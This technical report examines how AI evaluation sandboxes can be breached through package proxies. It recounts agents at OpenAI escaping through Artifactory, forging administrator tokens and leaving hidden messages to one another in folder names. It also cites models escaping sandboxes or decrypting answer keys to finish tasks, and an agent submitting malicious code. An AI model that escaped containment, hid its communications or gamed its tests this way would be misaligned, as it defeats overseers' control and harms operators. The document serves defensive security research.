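# Security of sandboxed AI evaluation environments against runtime supply-chain attacks

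## What is an AI evaluation sandbox, and why does it need packages?

An AI evaluation sandbox is an isolated container or virtual machine in which an AI agent's commands run while evaluators test it. AI companies and government institutes use sandboxes to measure what a model can do, including things it should never do on a live network, so they usually cut the sandbox off from the internet. Many sandboxes still let the agent install software packages, because most programming work depends on them. The servers and routes that deliver these packages eventually lead out of the sandbox. A runtime supply-chain attack is an attack on those servers and routes while the evaluation runs, and either the agent under test or an outsider can mount one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI mounted such an attack, getting out through the company's internal package server and reaching the production systems of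 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Agent, harness and sandbox

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a program the model may call with arguments, for instance to write a file or run a shell command. In each round, the model produces text. Ordinary software around the model parses that text, carries out any tool call in it, and adds the output to the messages the model receives in the next round. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

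The model can act on a machine only by emitting requests that other software carries out. What those requests can do depends on which software runs them, where it runs, and what permissions it has. Pirch and colleagues compare this to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel, the core program that controls what each request can reach.

An evaluation harness is the software that sets the task, passes the agent's commands to the sandbox and scores the result. A widely used example is Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in when the model asks for them. For example, to list the files in a directory, the model calls a Python function that runs outside the sandbox, in the same process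 as the rest of the evaluation. Only the listing command enters the container, and only its output comes back. AISI's current documentation, *Sandboxing*, states that setting up a sandbox does not move tools, agents or scorers into it. Each test item gets its own sandbox, so that one attempt cannot disturb another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, runs Inspect on a platform named Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the process that runs the Inspect loop as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The trusted process makes all the calls to the model and has open network access. The sandbox has no key for the model, no address at which to reach it, and, by default, no internet access, so an agent that takes over its whole container finds no model credentials there. Evaluators should expect such a takeover. AISI warns against relying on a restricted user account inside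 the container to hold an adversarial model, since a capable one may obtain full administrator rights.

AISI acknowledges a weak point in this separation. The harness receives output from the sandbox, so an agent might one day craft output that attacks Inspect's Python code. When AISI released the toolkit, it considered this a future risk and was still working on mitigations.

### The network boundary

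AISI sorts isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a virtual machine protects the host better than a container because it runs its own kernel instead of sharing the host's, but it doesn't fix a network rule that allows too much traffic. Package installation belongs to the network axis. Egress is the general term for both the traffic that leaves an environment and the routes by which it can leave.

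When an evaluator gives Inspect no network configuration for Docker, the common container software, Inspect generates one that turns networking off. However, an evaluator's own configuration file replaces the generated one completely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. AISI points out that someone who adds a file only to raise the memory limit will therefore put the sandbox online unless the file includes the line that turns networking off. With no configuration, a sandbox in METR's Hawk can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers of the same test item.

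Network rules like these restrict only what runs inside the sandbox. The harness reaches the sandbox through the interface that manages the containers, and most of Hawk's network policies don't restrict that path. A web-search tool that runs in the harness also keeps working when the container has no network. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can reach therefore has to check its tools as well as the container's network settings.

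Instead of allowing full network access or none, a sandbox can allow access only to a list of permitted hosts. The example list in METR's documentation contains just the two hosts that serve Python packages.

### One installation, step by step

A package registry is a server from which installers download software packages. Python's main registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and the standard installer is pip. The description below follows *pip install* and *Simple repository API*, two documents from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains these tools. Suppose an agent has to analyse a table and requests pandas, a popular library for this.

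1. The installer asks the index for the name. The index returns a list of files, one or more for each version of pandas. Each entry gives a download address, and normally also a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It may state which versions of Python the file suits.
2. The installer picks a version. The rule is simple: the latest one that satisfies the constraints. If the agent gave no constraint, that means the latest stable release.
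3. The installer works out the dependencies. Pandas needs other packages, among them numpy and python-dateutil, and python-dateutil needs a further package, six. For each of these the installer goes back to the index with a new name. Some indexes offer the list of dependencies as a separate small file; where they do not, the installer has to download the package itself to read it.
4. The installer downloads the chosen files. They need not be on the index server, since the specification puts no limit on where a registry keeps them. PyPI keeps its files on a second host, which explains the two entries in METR's list.
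5. If a file is a wheel, a ready-built archive, the installer can unpack it as it is. If it is a source distribution, the installer first hands it to a build backend, the program that turns source code into a wheel. Code from the package may run at this point, before anyone has imported the library or called a single function in it.
6. The installer puts the packages in place, dependencies first, so that the environment stays usable if something fails halfway.

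One short command has now sent several requests to at least two servers and may have run a stranger's build script. That script runs inside the sandbox with the sandbox's permissions, and sandboxes are meant to run untrusted code. But something outside the sandbox has to answer the requests in steps 1, 3 and 4. In this report, "dependency routing" means the rules that decide which server answers a request for a package name and which file it returns.

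### A package proxy or a snapshot mirror in the middle

Evaluators who do not want a sandbox to connect to PyPI can run their own server in between and set the installer to use it as its index. The installer goes through the same six steps and may behave no differently. What happens behind the server depends on its type. PyPA's *Package index mirrors and caches* sorts the available tools into caches, mirrors and proxies, but some products combine these functions, so a product's label is a poor guide to what it does.

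A package proxy fetches packages from public registries on request and keeps copies. When the agent requests pandas, the proxy returns its stored copy if it has one. Otherwise, the proxy sends its own request to PyPI, stores the response and passes it on. velodex's *From bandersnatch*, a migration guide for one such server, notes that a proxy in this mode is therefore empty until someone requests a package.

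A snapshot mirror holds a fixed, read-only copy of chosen packages and fetches nothing on request. Someone downloads the packages beforehand on a machine with internet access and then transfers them to the mirror. The smallest version is a folder. PyPA shows how to collect a project and its dependencies as wheels in a directory, then install from that directory with the index search turned off. Larger mirrors use a tool such as bandersnatch, which a rival tool's PyPI page describes as a manually updated mirror of a single index, without proxying. If the agent requests a package that the mirror doesn't hold, the installation fails.

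The two also differ in which version of a package is the latest. Through a proxy, the latest pandas is roughly the one on PyPI today, while on a snapshot mirror it is the latest as of the day the copy was made. This matters for reproducible installation, which means getting the same software from the same instructions later or on another machine. A lockfile, which records exact versions and usually hashes, can remove much of this difference.

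In both arrangements the sandbox contacts only an internal server, but a package proxy must itself be able to reach the public registries, and it makes outbound requests in response to requests from the sandbox. This is the important difference for containment, because it gives the sandbox transitive access, meaning that the sandbox can reach systems through the proxy that it may not contact directly. If the proxy works as intended, the sandbox can use this access only to download packages. The proxy is still hard to place on METR's map of trusted and untrusted parts, because the operator trusts it with outside access while it takes requests from an environment that the operator does not trust at all.

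### Why evaluators allow installation at all

Evaluators can instead install all the packages beforehand and leave the sandbox with no network. This works for some tests. A task with known, stable needs gains little from a live package server, and OpenAI planned to run some of its own workloads without internet or tools.

It works less well for long tasks with many possible solutions. The main reason, according to AISI, is that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need or how well it will use them. One agent may solve a data problem with pandas and another with a library the task's designer has never heard of. If the second agent fails because the library is missing, its score reflects the designer's guess as much as the model's ability. In tests of dangerous capabilities, this error makes a model look safer than it is.

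The other reason is realism. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* explains that many of the institute's evaluations require agents to browse documentation, work with code repositories or use third-party tools. It adds that an agent can infer from a very bare environment that it is in a test, and may then behave differently. This concern is a weaker argument for letting agents install packages than the need for unforeseen tools, because it would support almost any extra access.

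*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests a high-risk skill, turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Its 898 tasks use real vulnerabilities that have already been patched: 520 in ordinary application software, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must develop this into an attack that runs unauthorized code and retrieves a secret string, the flag.

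Wang and colleagues let their agents connect only to the Ubuntu and PyPI package repositories and the sources of the tools for building V8. An egress proxy blocked everything else, partly for security and partly so that agents could not look up answers on the web. This arrangement gave agents a large stock of tools and was supposed to keep the solutions from them.

### Why cyber evaluations run without production safeguards

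Commercial models come with filters that detect and stop requests for help with hacking. Wang and colleagues had these switched off through OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for approved security research. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks without filters, but none with the default filters on and ordinary prompts. In 88.2% of the filtered cases, the filter stopped the agent before its first tool call, and in the rest the agent never got past looking around. The filtered score therefore reflects how well the filter works. To decide how strong the safeguards must be, a developer needs the unfiltered score, because it measures what the model could do for someone who steals its weights or gets past the filter. OpenAI gives much the same reason for running such tests without its production classifiers.

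Without the filters, a model can still refuse requests because of its training, and Wang and colleagues counted 36 such refusals from GPT-5.4. But this kind of test removes one layer of protection while the agent has instructions to attack software, so protection depends more on the sandbox.

In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 captured the flag 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a vulnerability other than the one assigned. Often it had come across a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, an agent judged the assigned flaw unusable and looked for an entirely new way in. Wang and colleagues saw this within the target software, but an agent could also look for flaws in a package server it can contact.

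### OpenAI's container service before July 2026

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in a research system it calls container-as-a-service, which handled both training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each run got its own container. The system was meant to give the agent a usable computer, with a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages, and to control the network boundary separately from the container. The network rules varied in strictness by dataset or workload.

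The containers were supposed to get packages from internal servers and never contact public registries directly. The server most relevant here is Artifactory, a commercial JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. This setup was meant to limit direct external access and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also read internet content through a web cache with centrally set rules. Together, these controls were supposed to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and to let OpenAI see which model had done what on the network.

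In the terms used here, Artifactory was a package proxy, and it had the outward connection that a proxy needs. In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described it as a proxy and cache for package registries, and said that installing packages through it was the only network access the benchmark environment allowed. The technical report instead lists it among "internal package mirrors", which suggests a fixed stock of files.

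Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode on OpenAI's premises and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and the software it was to attack ran in another container. But the agents all installed their packages from the same Artifactory instance, and many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

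## How does an attack through the installation path differ from a malicious package or poisoned weights?

Poisoned weights, malicious packages and runtime attacks all reach an evaluation through something it obtains from elsewhere, but they differ in what the attacker changes. Poisoned weights change the model under test, and a malicious package changes the code delivered to the machine. A runtime attack changes how the package server behaves, though every package it delivers may still be genuine.

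| | Poisoned weights | Malicious package | Runtime attack on the delivery service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | Someone who can influence the training data or replace the model file | Someone who controls a package, or a name that users may mistake for it | The agent under test, or an outsider |
| What changes | The model's behaviour | The code that the installer puts in place | What the package server contacts, stores or permits |
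| When | Before the evaluation | Before the installation | During the evaluation |
| Boundary crossed | From an outside supplier into the developer's model store | From a public registry into the machine that installs | From the sandbox into the package server, and on to other systems |
| Check that can catch it | The publisher's hash, if the tampering came after release; otherwise behavioural tests and records of the training data | Malware scans, hashes recorded before the compromise, release delays | Limits on what the server can contact and store, and logs of both |

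Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) describes two ways to corrupt them through the training data: poisoning, which disrupts the model's performance, and backdoors, which produce a response the attacker chose when a trigger appears. An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint, the saved file of weights. Comparing hashes catches changes made after the publisher recorded the file's hash, but not a backdoor from training, which was already in the file. A model with such a backdoor can get a misleading score even in a perfect sandbox.

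The table's columns overlap in places. Some models come with Python code that runs when a program loads them, and Gao and colleagues note that developers often switch on the option that permits this. A malicious package also has the network access of the sandbox it runs in, so it can attack the package server just as the agent can.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. It is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. In March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole credentials.

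LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. This exposed an API token, a secret string that authorises uploads to PyPI. PyPI points out that such tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one long after stealing it. With the token, the attackers could publish under LiteLLM's real name. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new project, and the victim has to mistype a name or follow a bad recommendation to install it, but LiteLLM users could get the malware through an ordinary upgrade.

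Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 soon after. PyPI reports that the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. Schaumann's notice to a security mailing list, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), adds that the malware installed a backdoor. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) told anyone who had installed and run the package to assume that all credentials available to it had leaked, and to replace them. PyPI also describes a cycle in which attackers use tokens stolen from developers' machines to insert malware into more packages, which then collect more tokens. The Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of a second package, telnyx.

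PyPI received the first user report of the malicious LiteLLM versions 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined them about 1 hour 12 minutes later. It puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the download count better. Over 40 minutes, the downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700 for all versions together. Over PyPI's two and a half hours, they average about 780 a minute, or about 46% of the normal rate, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations take the latest version.

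The number of downloads can overstate or understate the number of infected machines. A build system may download the same package many times a day, while a package proxy may download it once and pass it to hundreds of sandboxes.

Pinned versions protected some users. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the university's copy of LiteLLM's summary, states that the attack did not affect customers running the official LiteLLM Docker image, which pins its dependencies. A lockfile with hashes from before 24 March would also have kept the malicious versions out. But a lockfile generated during the exposure could have recorded a malicious file's hash, and later checks against it would have passed.

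On 30 March the company announced a clean version from a rebuilt release pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the new pipeline has isolated environments and stronger security gates. Attackers compromised the pipeline again on 21 October. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 carried malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely.

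A package like this can do the most damage outside the sandbox, because the harness also needs packages and works much closer to the model credentials. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that Hawk installs an evaluation's own Python packages outside the sandboxes, in the same program that calls the model. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure software deployments, a logged proxy limited the agents' traffic to package and image registries, while software builds on the grading side had unrestricted outbound network access. Evaluators therefore need to check packages on the trusted side at least as carefully as those the agent installs.

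### Genuine files from a misused server

A malware scan searches a package for suspicious behaviour, but even some malicious packages can evade it. Gao and colleagues showed that a Python dependency can overwrite variables in the program that imports it, because the two share memory. An attacker can use this to weaken a machine-learning model without the system calls or network traffic that conventional defences look for. Such code can be hidden in many dependencies. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's transformers library, compared with 14 for requests, a common networking library.

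A hash check is stricter than a scan, since any change to a file changes its hash, but both examine only the package files. Suppose an agent installs a genuine copy of pandas, and every archive passes the scan and matches the lockfile. In the same session, the agent gets the package proxy to contact an unrelated host and return the response. This is server-side request forgery. The response never passes through the installer, so the installer can't check it. The agent might also leave a file on the proxy for another run to read.

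Hash checks help against cache poisoning, where the proxy stores the wrong content under a trusted name. The installer will reject the substituted file if the installer has a hash from a source other than the poisoned proxy.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar problem with an approved destination at Anthropic. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine whose egress proxy permits traffic to Anthropic's API because the product needs it. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct Claude to upload other files through that API with the attacker's key. Because the API was on the allowlist, the proxy let the files through to the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist should be understood as "a capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because it opens every function of the hosts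 on it. A rule that lets a sandbox contact a package proxy likewise opens every function the proxy offers at that address, including any unrelated to downloading packages.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a FORTRAN compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the billing file. A user without that permission ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

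The definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* has four conditions. Let U be the user, D the deputy, and (o, r) a privilege, meaning the right r over the object o.

1. U does not hold (o, r).
2. D holds (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence, D exercises (o, r).

If U is the sandbox, D is the package proxy, and the privilege is sending requests to some outside host, these conditions describe an agent getting out through the proxy. They also describe an ordinary installation of pandas, in which the sandbox is not allowed to contact PyPI, so it requests pandas from the proxy, which is allowed to contact PyPI and does. The definition therefore does not distinguish the use the operator wanted from abuse. A package proxy exists to act for a user with less access than it has, so its safety depends on how narrowly it limits the requests it acts on.

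*Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes a deputy that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself. A firewall beyond the proxy receives traffic from the proxy's address, so rules written for the sandbox's address don't apply. If many runs also share one login, as they did at OpenAI, the login doesn't show which run made the request.

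In work on AI agents, the deputy is often the agent itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices, a message in the inbox contains a payment request, and a finance sub-agent with valid credentials makes the payment. In an attack on a package proxy, the agent is the user without authority, and the deputy is ordinary server software.

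### Transitive access on a small graph

How far an agent can get depends on what each service along the way is allowed to contact. Suppose a sandbox can contact only the package proxy. The proxy can contact only PyPI's index, PyPI's file host, an Ubuntu repository, an internal storage server and an internal login server. The login server can contact only an internal code repository, an internal secrets store and an internal cluster manager.

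Let A(x) be the set of destinations that x may contact, and F the set of services that the agent can cause to forward requests of its choice. The reachable set R starts as A(sandbox). It then gains A(s) for every service s in both R and F, and this step repeats until R stops growing.

| Services that forward (F) | Reachable set (R) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy | 1 |
| The proxy | The proxy and its five destinations | 6 |
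| The proxy and the login server | All of these and the three further internal systems | 9 |

The sandbox's own network rules are identical in all three rows. If the proxy may contact any public host, the second row includes the whole public internet. A short list of permitted hosts can allow nearly as much access if one of them fetches other addresses on request. OpenAI's agents, for example, passed some of their requests through a public website-screenshot service. After the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that blocking direct internet access is not enough when workloads can exploit services that "may provide transitive paths outside the intended environment".

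R is an upper limit on what the agent can use, because a particular fault may allow only some kinds of request and the secrets store may still require a password. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, separates containment, which determines what an agent can reach, from authorisation, which determines what it may do there. In its example, an agent with legitimate access to a gym's booking system cancelled a reservation it should not have touched, without breaking containment. A package proxy can fail at both containment and authorisation if it holds credentials for the systems behind it and attaches them to the requests it forwards.

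The same calculation applies to services other than package servers. METR warns that some model providers run web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. It advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Operators of METR's platform can also configure it to reject model requests that refer to an image or file by web address.

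### Shared state

A service that stores data can connect runs to one another even if it forwards nothing. Suppose an operator starts 1,200 runs, each in its own sandbox with no route to any other, and lets them all write to one package server. Any two runs can now exchange messages by leaving files there, which creates 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 possible channels between pairs of runs.

This counts possible channels, and most pairs may never use theirs. But a single note can reach all 1,199 other runs, and it stays on the server after the run that wrote it ends. Dividing the runs into 12 groups of 100, each with its own server, would leave 12 × 4,950 = 59,400 channels, about 8% of the original number, and giving each run a separate store would leave none.

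OpenAI's agents wrote their notes with the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to communicate like this. Removing write permission prevents agents from leaving notes this way, but a proxy that caches each package on first request still changes when an agent downloads a new one. In principle, another run could infer from a fast response that someone had already requested that package.

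### Careless agents, score-seeking agents and outside attackers

A careless agent causes damage without trying to bypass restrictions. It may run a destructive command or use a connection just because it is open. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern and described models that actively attack their sandboxes as a future concern. Similarly, the isolation in *FDE-Bench* "targets accidental and opportunistic access". An allowlist and a logged proxy are reasonable protection against such an agent because it won't search the proxy for unknown flaws.

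If the intended route to a solution is blocked, a capable agent seeking a score will search for another, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified a benchmark in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Such models can also learn a lot about their surroundings. In an AISI experiment, an agent told to explore identified the institute, the operator's full name and part of the cloud infrastructure, although it had no external access beyond internal proxies to language models. Evaluators testing such agents should assume that the package server has a flaw and limit what the server can reach.

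An outside attacker may want the evaluator's credentials, the model's weights or a false result. The attacker can publish a malicious package, as in the LiteLLM case, or attack the package server directly. Anthropic lists attacks on an agent's proxy as a risk from external attackers, but at OpenAI the attack came from the agents under test. An agent can also become the outside attacker in someone else's supply chain. On 28 July, AISI discovered that, during a test, one of its agents had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project.

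AISI's engineering playbook recommends matching containment to the risk of the work. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products under a threat model labelled T0.H2.N2, after AISI's three axes of tools, host and network. In this model, a single operator runs untrusted code, such as agent-written Python, on its own infrastructure. Code inside the sandboxes could reach between 5 and 12 of 14 kernel features that known exploits use, depending on the product. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that the operator trusts the infrastructure, and they exclude attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes. A package proxy is part of that trusted infrastructure, so a sandbox could do well on all their measurements while the proxy next to it forwards any request. The network grade would also leave out this risk if evaluators based it only on direct connections.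 To cover transitive access, they would have to grade the reachable set R, assuming that the proxy can be made to forward requests.

### Is this ordinary network security under a new name?

The confused deputy is an old problem. MITRE's *CWE-441* classifies it as a general weakness, typically independent of any particular language or technology, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also states that it is not specific to AI agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists features that make the problem harder when the deputy is an agent, such as probabilistic decisions and hostile requests hidden in documents. A package proxy has neither, so its case is closer to that of the FORTRAN compiler than to most problems in agent security. OpenAI writes that attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and still recommends least privilege,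 segmentation and strong authentication. The term "supply-chain attack" is also debatable, because nobody tampers with the packages in a pure forwarding attack.

The objection is right about the faults and most of the remedies, but a package proxy configured for a company's programmers is not adequate for an evaluation. The company largely trusts its programmers, and few of them look for flaws in the package server. An agent in a cyber evaluation is instructed to attack software, runs without some of its usual safeguards, and may work alongside hundreds of copies that can share what they find. Programmers who leave each other notes on the package server also do the company little harm. In an evaluation, such a note can let an agent solve a task it would otherwise have failed, which makes the score wrong even if no traffic reaches the internet.

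## What weaknesses does a package proxy bring into the environment?

A package proxy gives the agent access to a complex server that can reach the internet. Between 27 July and 28 August 2026, JFrog published 43 vulnerabilities in Artifactory, the proxy that OpenAI used. Some let users send requests through the server or obtain administrator rights. Others let them run code on it, read private data or write to places they shouldn't have access to. JFrog's severity ratings are a poor guide to which of these matter most in an evaluation, because a vulnerability that is moderately serious for an ordinary company can remove a sandbox's whole network boundary.

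### Why the proxy is a large target

A package proxy gives attackers much more to target than a server that only hands out files from a folder, partly because it handles many package formats. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the release notes for installations that customers run themselves, mentions more than twenty, from Python and Debian packages to container images and Hugging Face models. Each format has its own kind of index and its own way of finding dependencies, so each needs its own code. The number keeps growing. Version 7.161.15, which fixed nine of the vulnerabilities, also added support for Lua packages and two kinds of package for AI agents.

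The proxy opens files written by strangers because it has to read package metadata to build an index. It holds credentials, which can include logins for private registries and the key it uses to sign its users' access tokens. It also needs writable storage for its copies of packages and an outbound connection to fetch them.

Few evaluations need all of this, but an agent with access to a general-purpose proxy can look for flaws in the code for any format the operator has set up, including formats no task uses. Four of the six server-side request forgery flaws on JFrog's list are in the code for Terraform, Ansible, Cargo and CocoaPods, which a test like ExploitGym has no obvious need for.

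### Request forwarding

A package index can list files on other servers, so a proxy may have to fetch from addresses its operator did not choose. This happens with some plug-ins for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure. If the proxy doesn't check these addresses against a list of permitted destinations, a user who can influence the address can direct the proxy to any server.

CVE-2026-65924, a vulnerability in Artifactory's Terraform support, let a logged-in user make the software send requests to arbitrary destinations and receive the responses, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail*. CVE-2026-65925 has much the same effect in the code for Cargo, Rust's package manager. The user needs only read access to a Cargo repository, according to *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An evaluator who offers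 Rust packages gives every agent that access.

These faults are so useful to an agent because the proxy returns the response to it. This gives the agent a working connection to the web through a server that the firewall allows. If the proxy sent the request but discarded the response, the agent could still leak information but could not look anything up.

A forwarded request can also reach an internal destination. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) describes a URL-validation fault that could expose internal services and cached responses. In OpenAI's incident, one forwarded request reached an interface of Artifactory itself through the server's loopback address, which normally only programs on the same machine can contact. Anyone who can use the proxy this way can access services that rely on their network position for protection and require no login.

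JFrog's Terraform support used to follow any external address, which was convenient for ordinary users but also gave an agent a way out of the sandbox. JFrog fixed this by refusing external addresses that an administrator hasn't approved. It warned customers that legitimate addresses might stop working until someone approved them.

### Token validation

Programs log in to Artifactory with tokens. Each token lists its holder's rights, called its scope, and has a signature to show that the server issued it. The server must check both whenever it accepts a token. JFrog attributes CVE-2026-65616 to incorrect validation of the signature on refresh tokens, which programs exchange for new access tokens. The flaw let non-administrators obtain a signed administrator token. In CVE-2026-42016, the server checked the token's signature and issuer but not its scope.

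Either fault can turn permission to download packages into control of the server. An administrator can create accounts and change where repositories get their files. Plugins run code on the server, and an administrator could install them over the network by default until JFrog changed that default on 5 September 2026. A sandboxed agent can therefore change some of the rules meant to contain it, and the changes remain after its container is gone.

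### Unsafe processing of package contents

CVE-2026-65617 is a deserialisation fault in how Artifactory handles Ruby packages (gems). JFrog warns that it could let a low-privileged user run code on the server. Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into the objects a program works with. In some formats, the bytes determine which objects the program creates, so a malicious file can make the program run code while reading it.

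Evaluators expect hostile files, so they open them in a container that holds no valuable credentials. A package proxy may open the same files outside that container, in an environment that also holds its signing key. At OpenAI, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory's gem processing to run code there, stole the signing key, and used it to make administrator tokens that the server accepted. Upgrading the software fixes the flaw, but a stolen key keeps working until the operator replaces it.

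Archives cause a simpler version of the problem. An archive stores a path for each file, and a program that extracts files to those paths without checking them may write outside the intended folder. CVE-2026-65921 is a flaw of this type in the handling of build artifacts.

### Missing authorisation

In 14 of the 43 cases, Artifactory failed to check whether a user was allowed to make a particular request. Four of these are nearly the same fault in different formats: NuGet, Puppet, Composer and OCI, the standard format for container images. In each, a user without permission to read a repository could read metadata about its packages. The repetition suggests that the code for each format makes its own permission checks, so developers could omit a check whenever they add a format.

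The risk from a package proxy depends partly on what else its server holds. A server that holds only copies of public packages has little confidential data to expose. A company's general server may also hold internal software and its build records. CVE-2026-66018, which JFrog classifies as information exposure, could reveal secrets from another repository's build settings. If the same server stores benchmark material, an agent may find answers there without reaching the internet.

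A missing check in CVE-2026-65922 let a user with limited rights write to restricted internal metadata. CVE-2026-68753 let an unauthenticated user get restricted content if the proxy held credentials for the outside registry and the operator had configured it in a certain way. In that case, the proxy is a confused deputy because it uses its own credentials on behalf of an unauthenticated user.

### Storage that users can write to

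When a user requests a package through a proxy, the proxy may write to its store to cache it. Artifactory controls this with a permission to deploy and cache, so an account meant only for downloading can have write access. When JFrog disclosed a cache-poisoning vulnerability in 2024, it advised customers who could not upgrade to turn off anonymous access or remove that permission from the anonymous account.

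If a package proxy's write checks fail, someone can place content where others will find it. CVE-2026-66382 let a logged-in user write files outside Artifactory's working directory. CVE-2026-69105 let an unauthenticated attacker make the server cache untrusted package content, which can lead to cache poisoning.

Even if every check works, agents can leave notes in the proxy's store, as they did at OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) attributes this to an upload credential left behind. OpenAI found that agents later put messages in folder names, so scanning file contents would not stop the messages.

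### One credential for many runs

Sharing one credential among workloads, as OpenAI did, would be a design fault even on a server without vulnerabilities. The credential must carry every permission that any of the workloads needs, so if one workload uploads files, an agent that only installs Python packages can upload them too. An operator who notices abuse can't revoke one run's access without cutting off all the others. If the credential doesn't expire, an agent can also pass it on to later runs.

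Sharing a login also makes the login requirement in many advisories less of a barrier. In 29 of the 43 cases, JFrog describes an attacker with no login or with the rights of an ordinary or low-privileged user. At a company, requiring a login limits the attack to people the company employs and can identify, but an agent in an evaluation already meets the requirement if it has a login for installing packages. For example, the token fault CVE-2026-65616 required an ordinary account, and many runs at OpenAI had one.

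A safer design gives each run its own credential, which grants read access only to the repositories the task needs and expires when the run ends. In October 2026, JFrog added an option for short-lived access limited to particular resources, intended for automated software builds. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents began to leave messages in folder names on 8 July, so an operator also has to make the store read-only for agents.

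### What JFrog's advisories add up to

The table groups the 43 vulnerabilities by the type of weakness that JFrog assigned to each.

| Class | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect authorisation | 0 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 18 |
| Faulty login or signature checks | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| File paths outside the permitted folder | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
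| Unsafe deserialisation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Untrusted content in the cache | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 43 |

JFrog published these within 33 days. Its list has only 20 earlier entries: one from 2021, eight from 2022, two from 2023, eight from 2024, none from 2025 and one from January 2026. None of the 20 is a case of server-side request forgery.

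People and AI models probably searched Artifactory for vulnerabilities much harder than before, since the software is unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted on 28 July that the release notes for version 7.161.15 credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. The Terraform fault was also in every version before 7.111.18 and in several newer series, so it already existed when JFrog's list contained no request forgery vulnerabilities.

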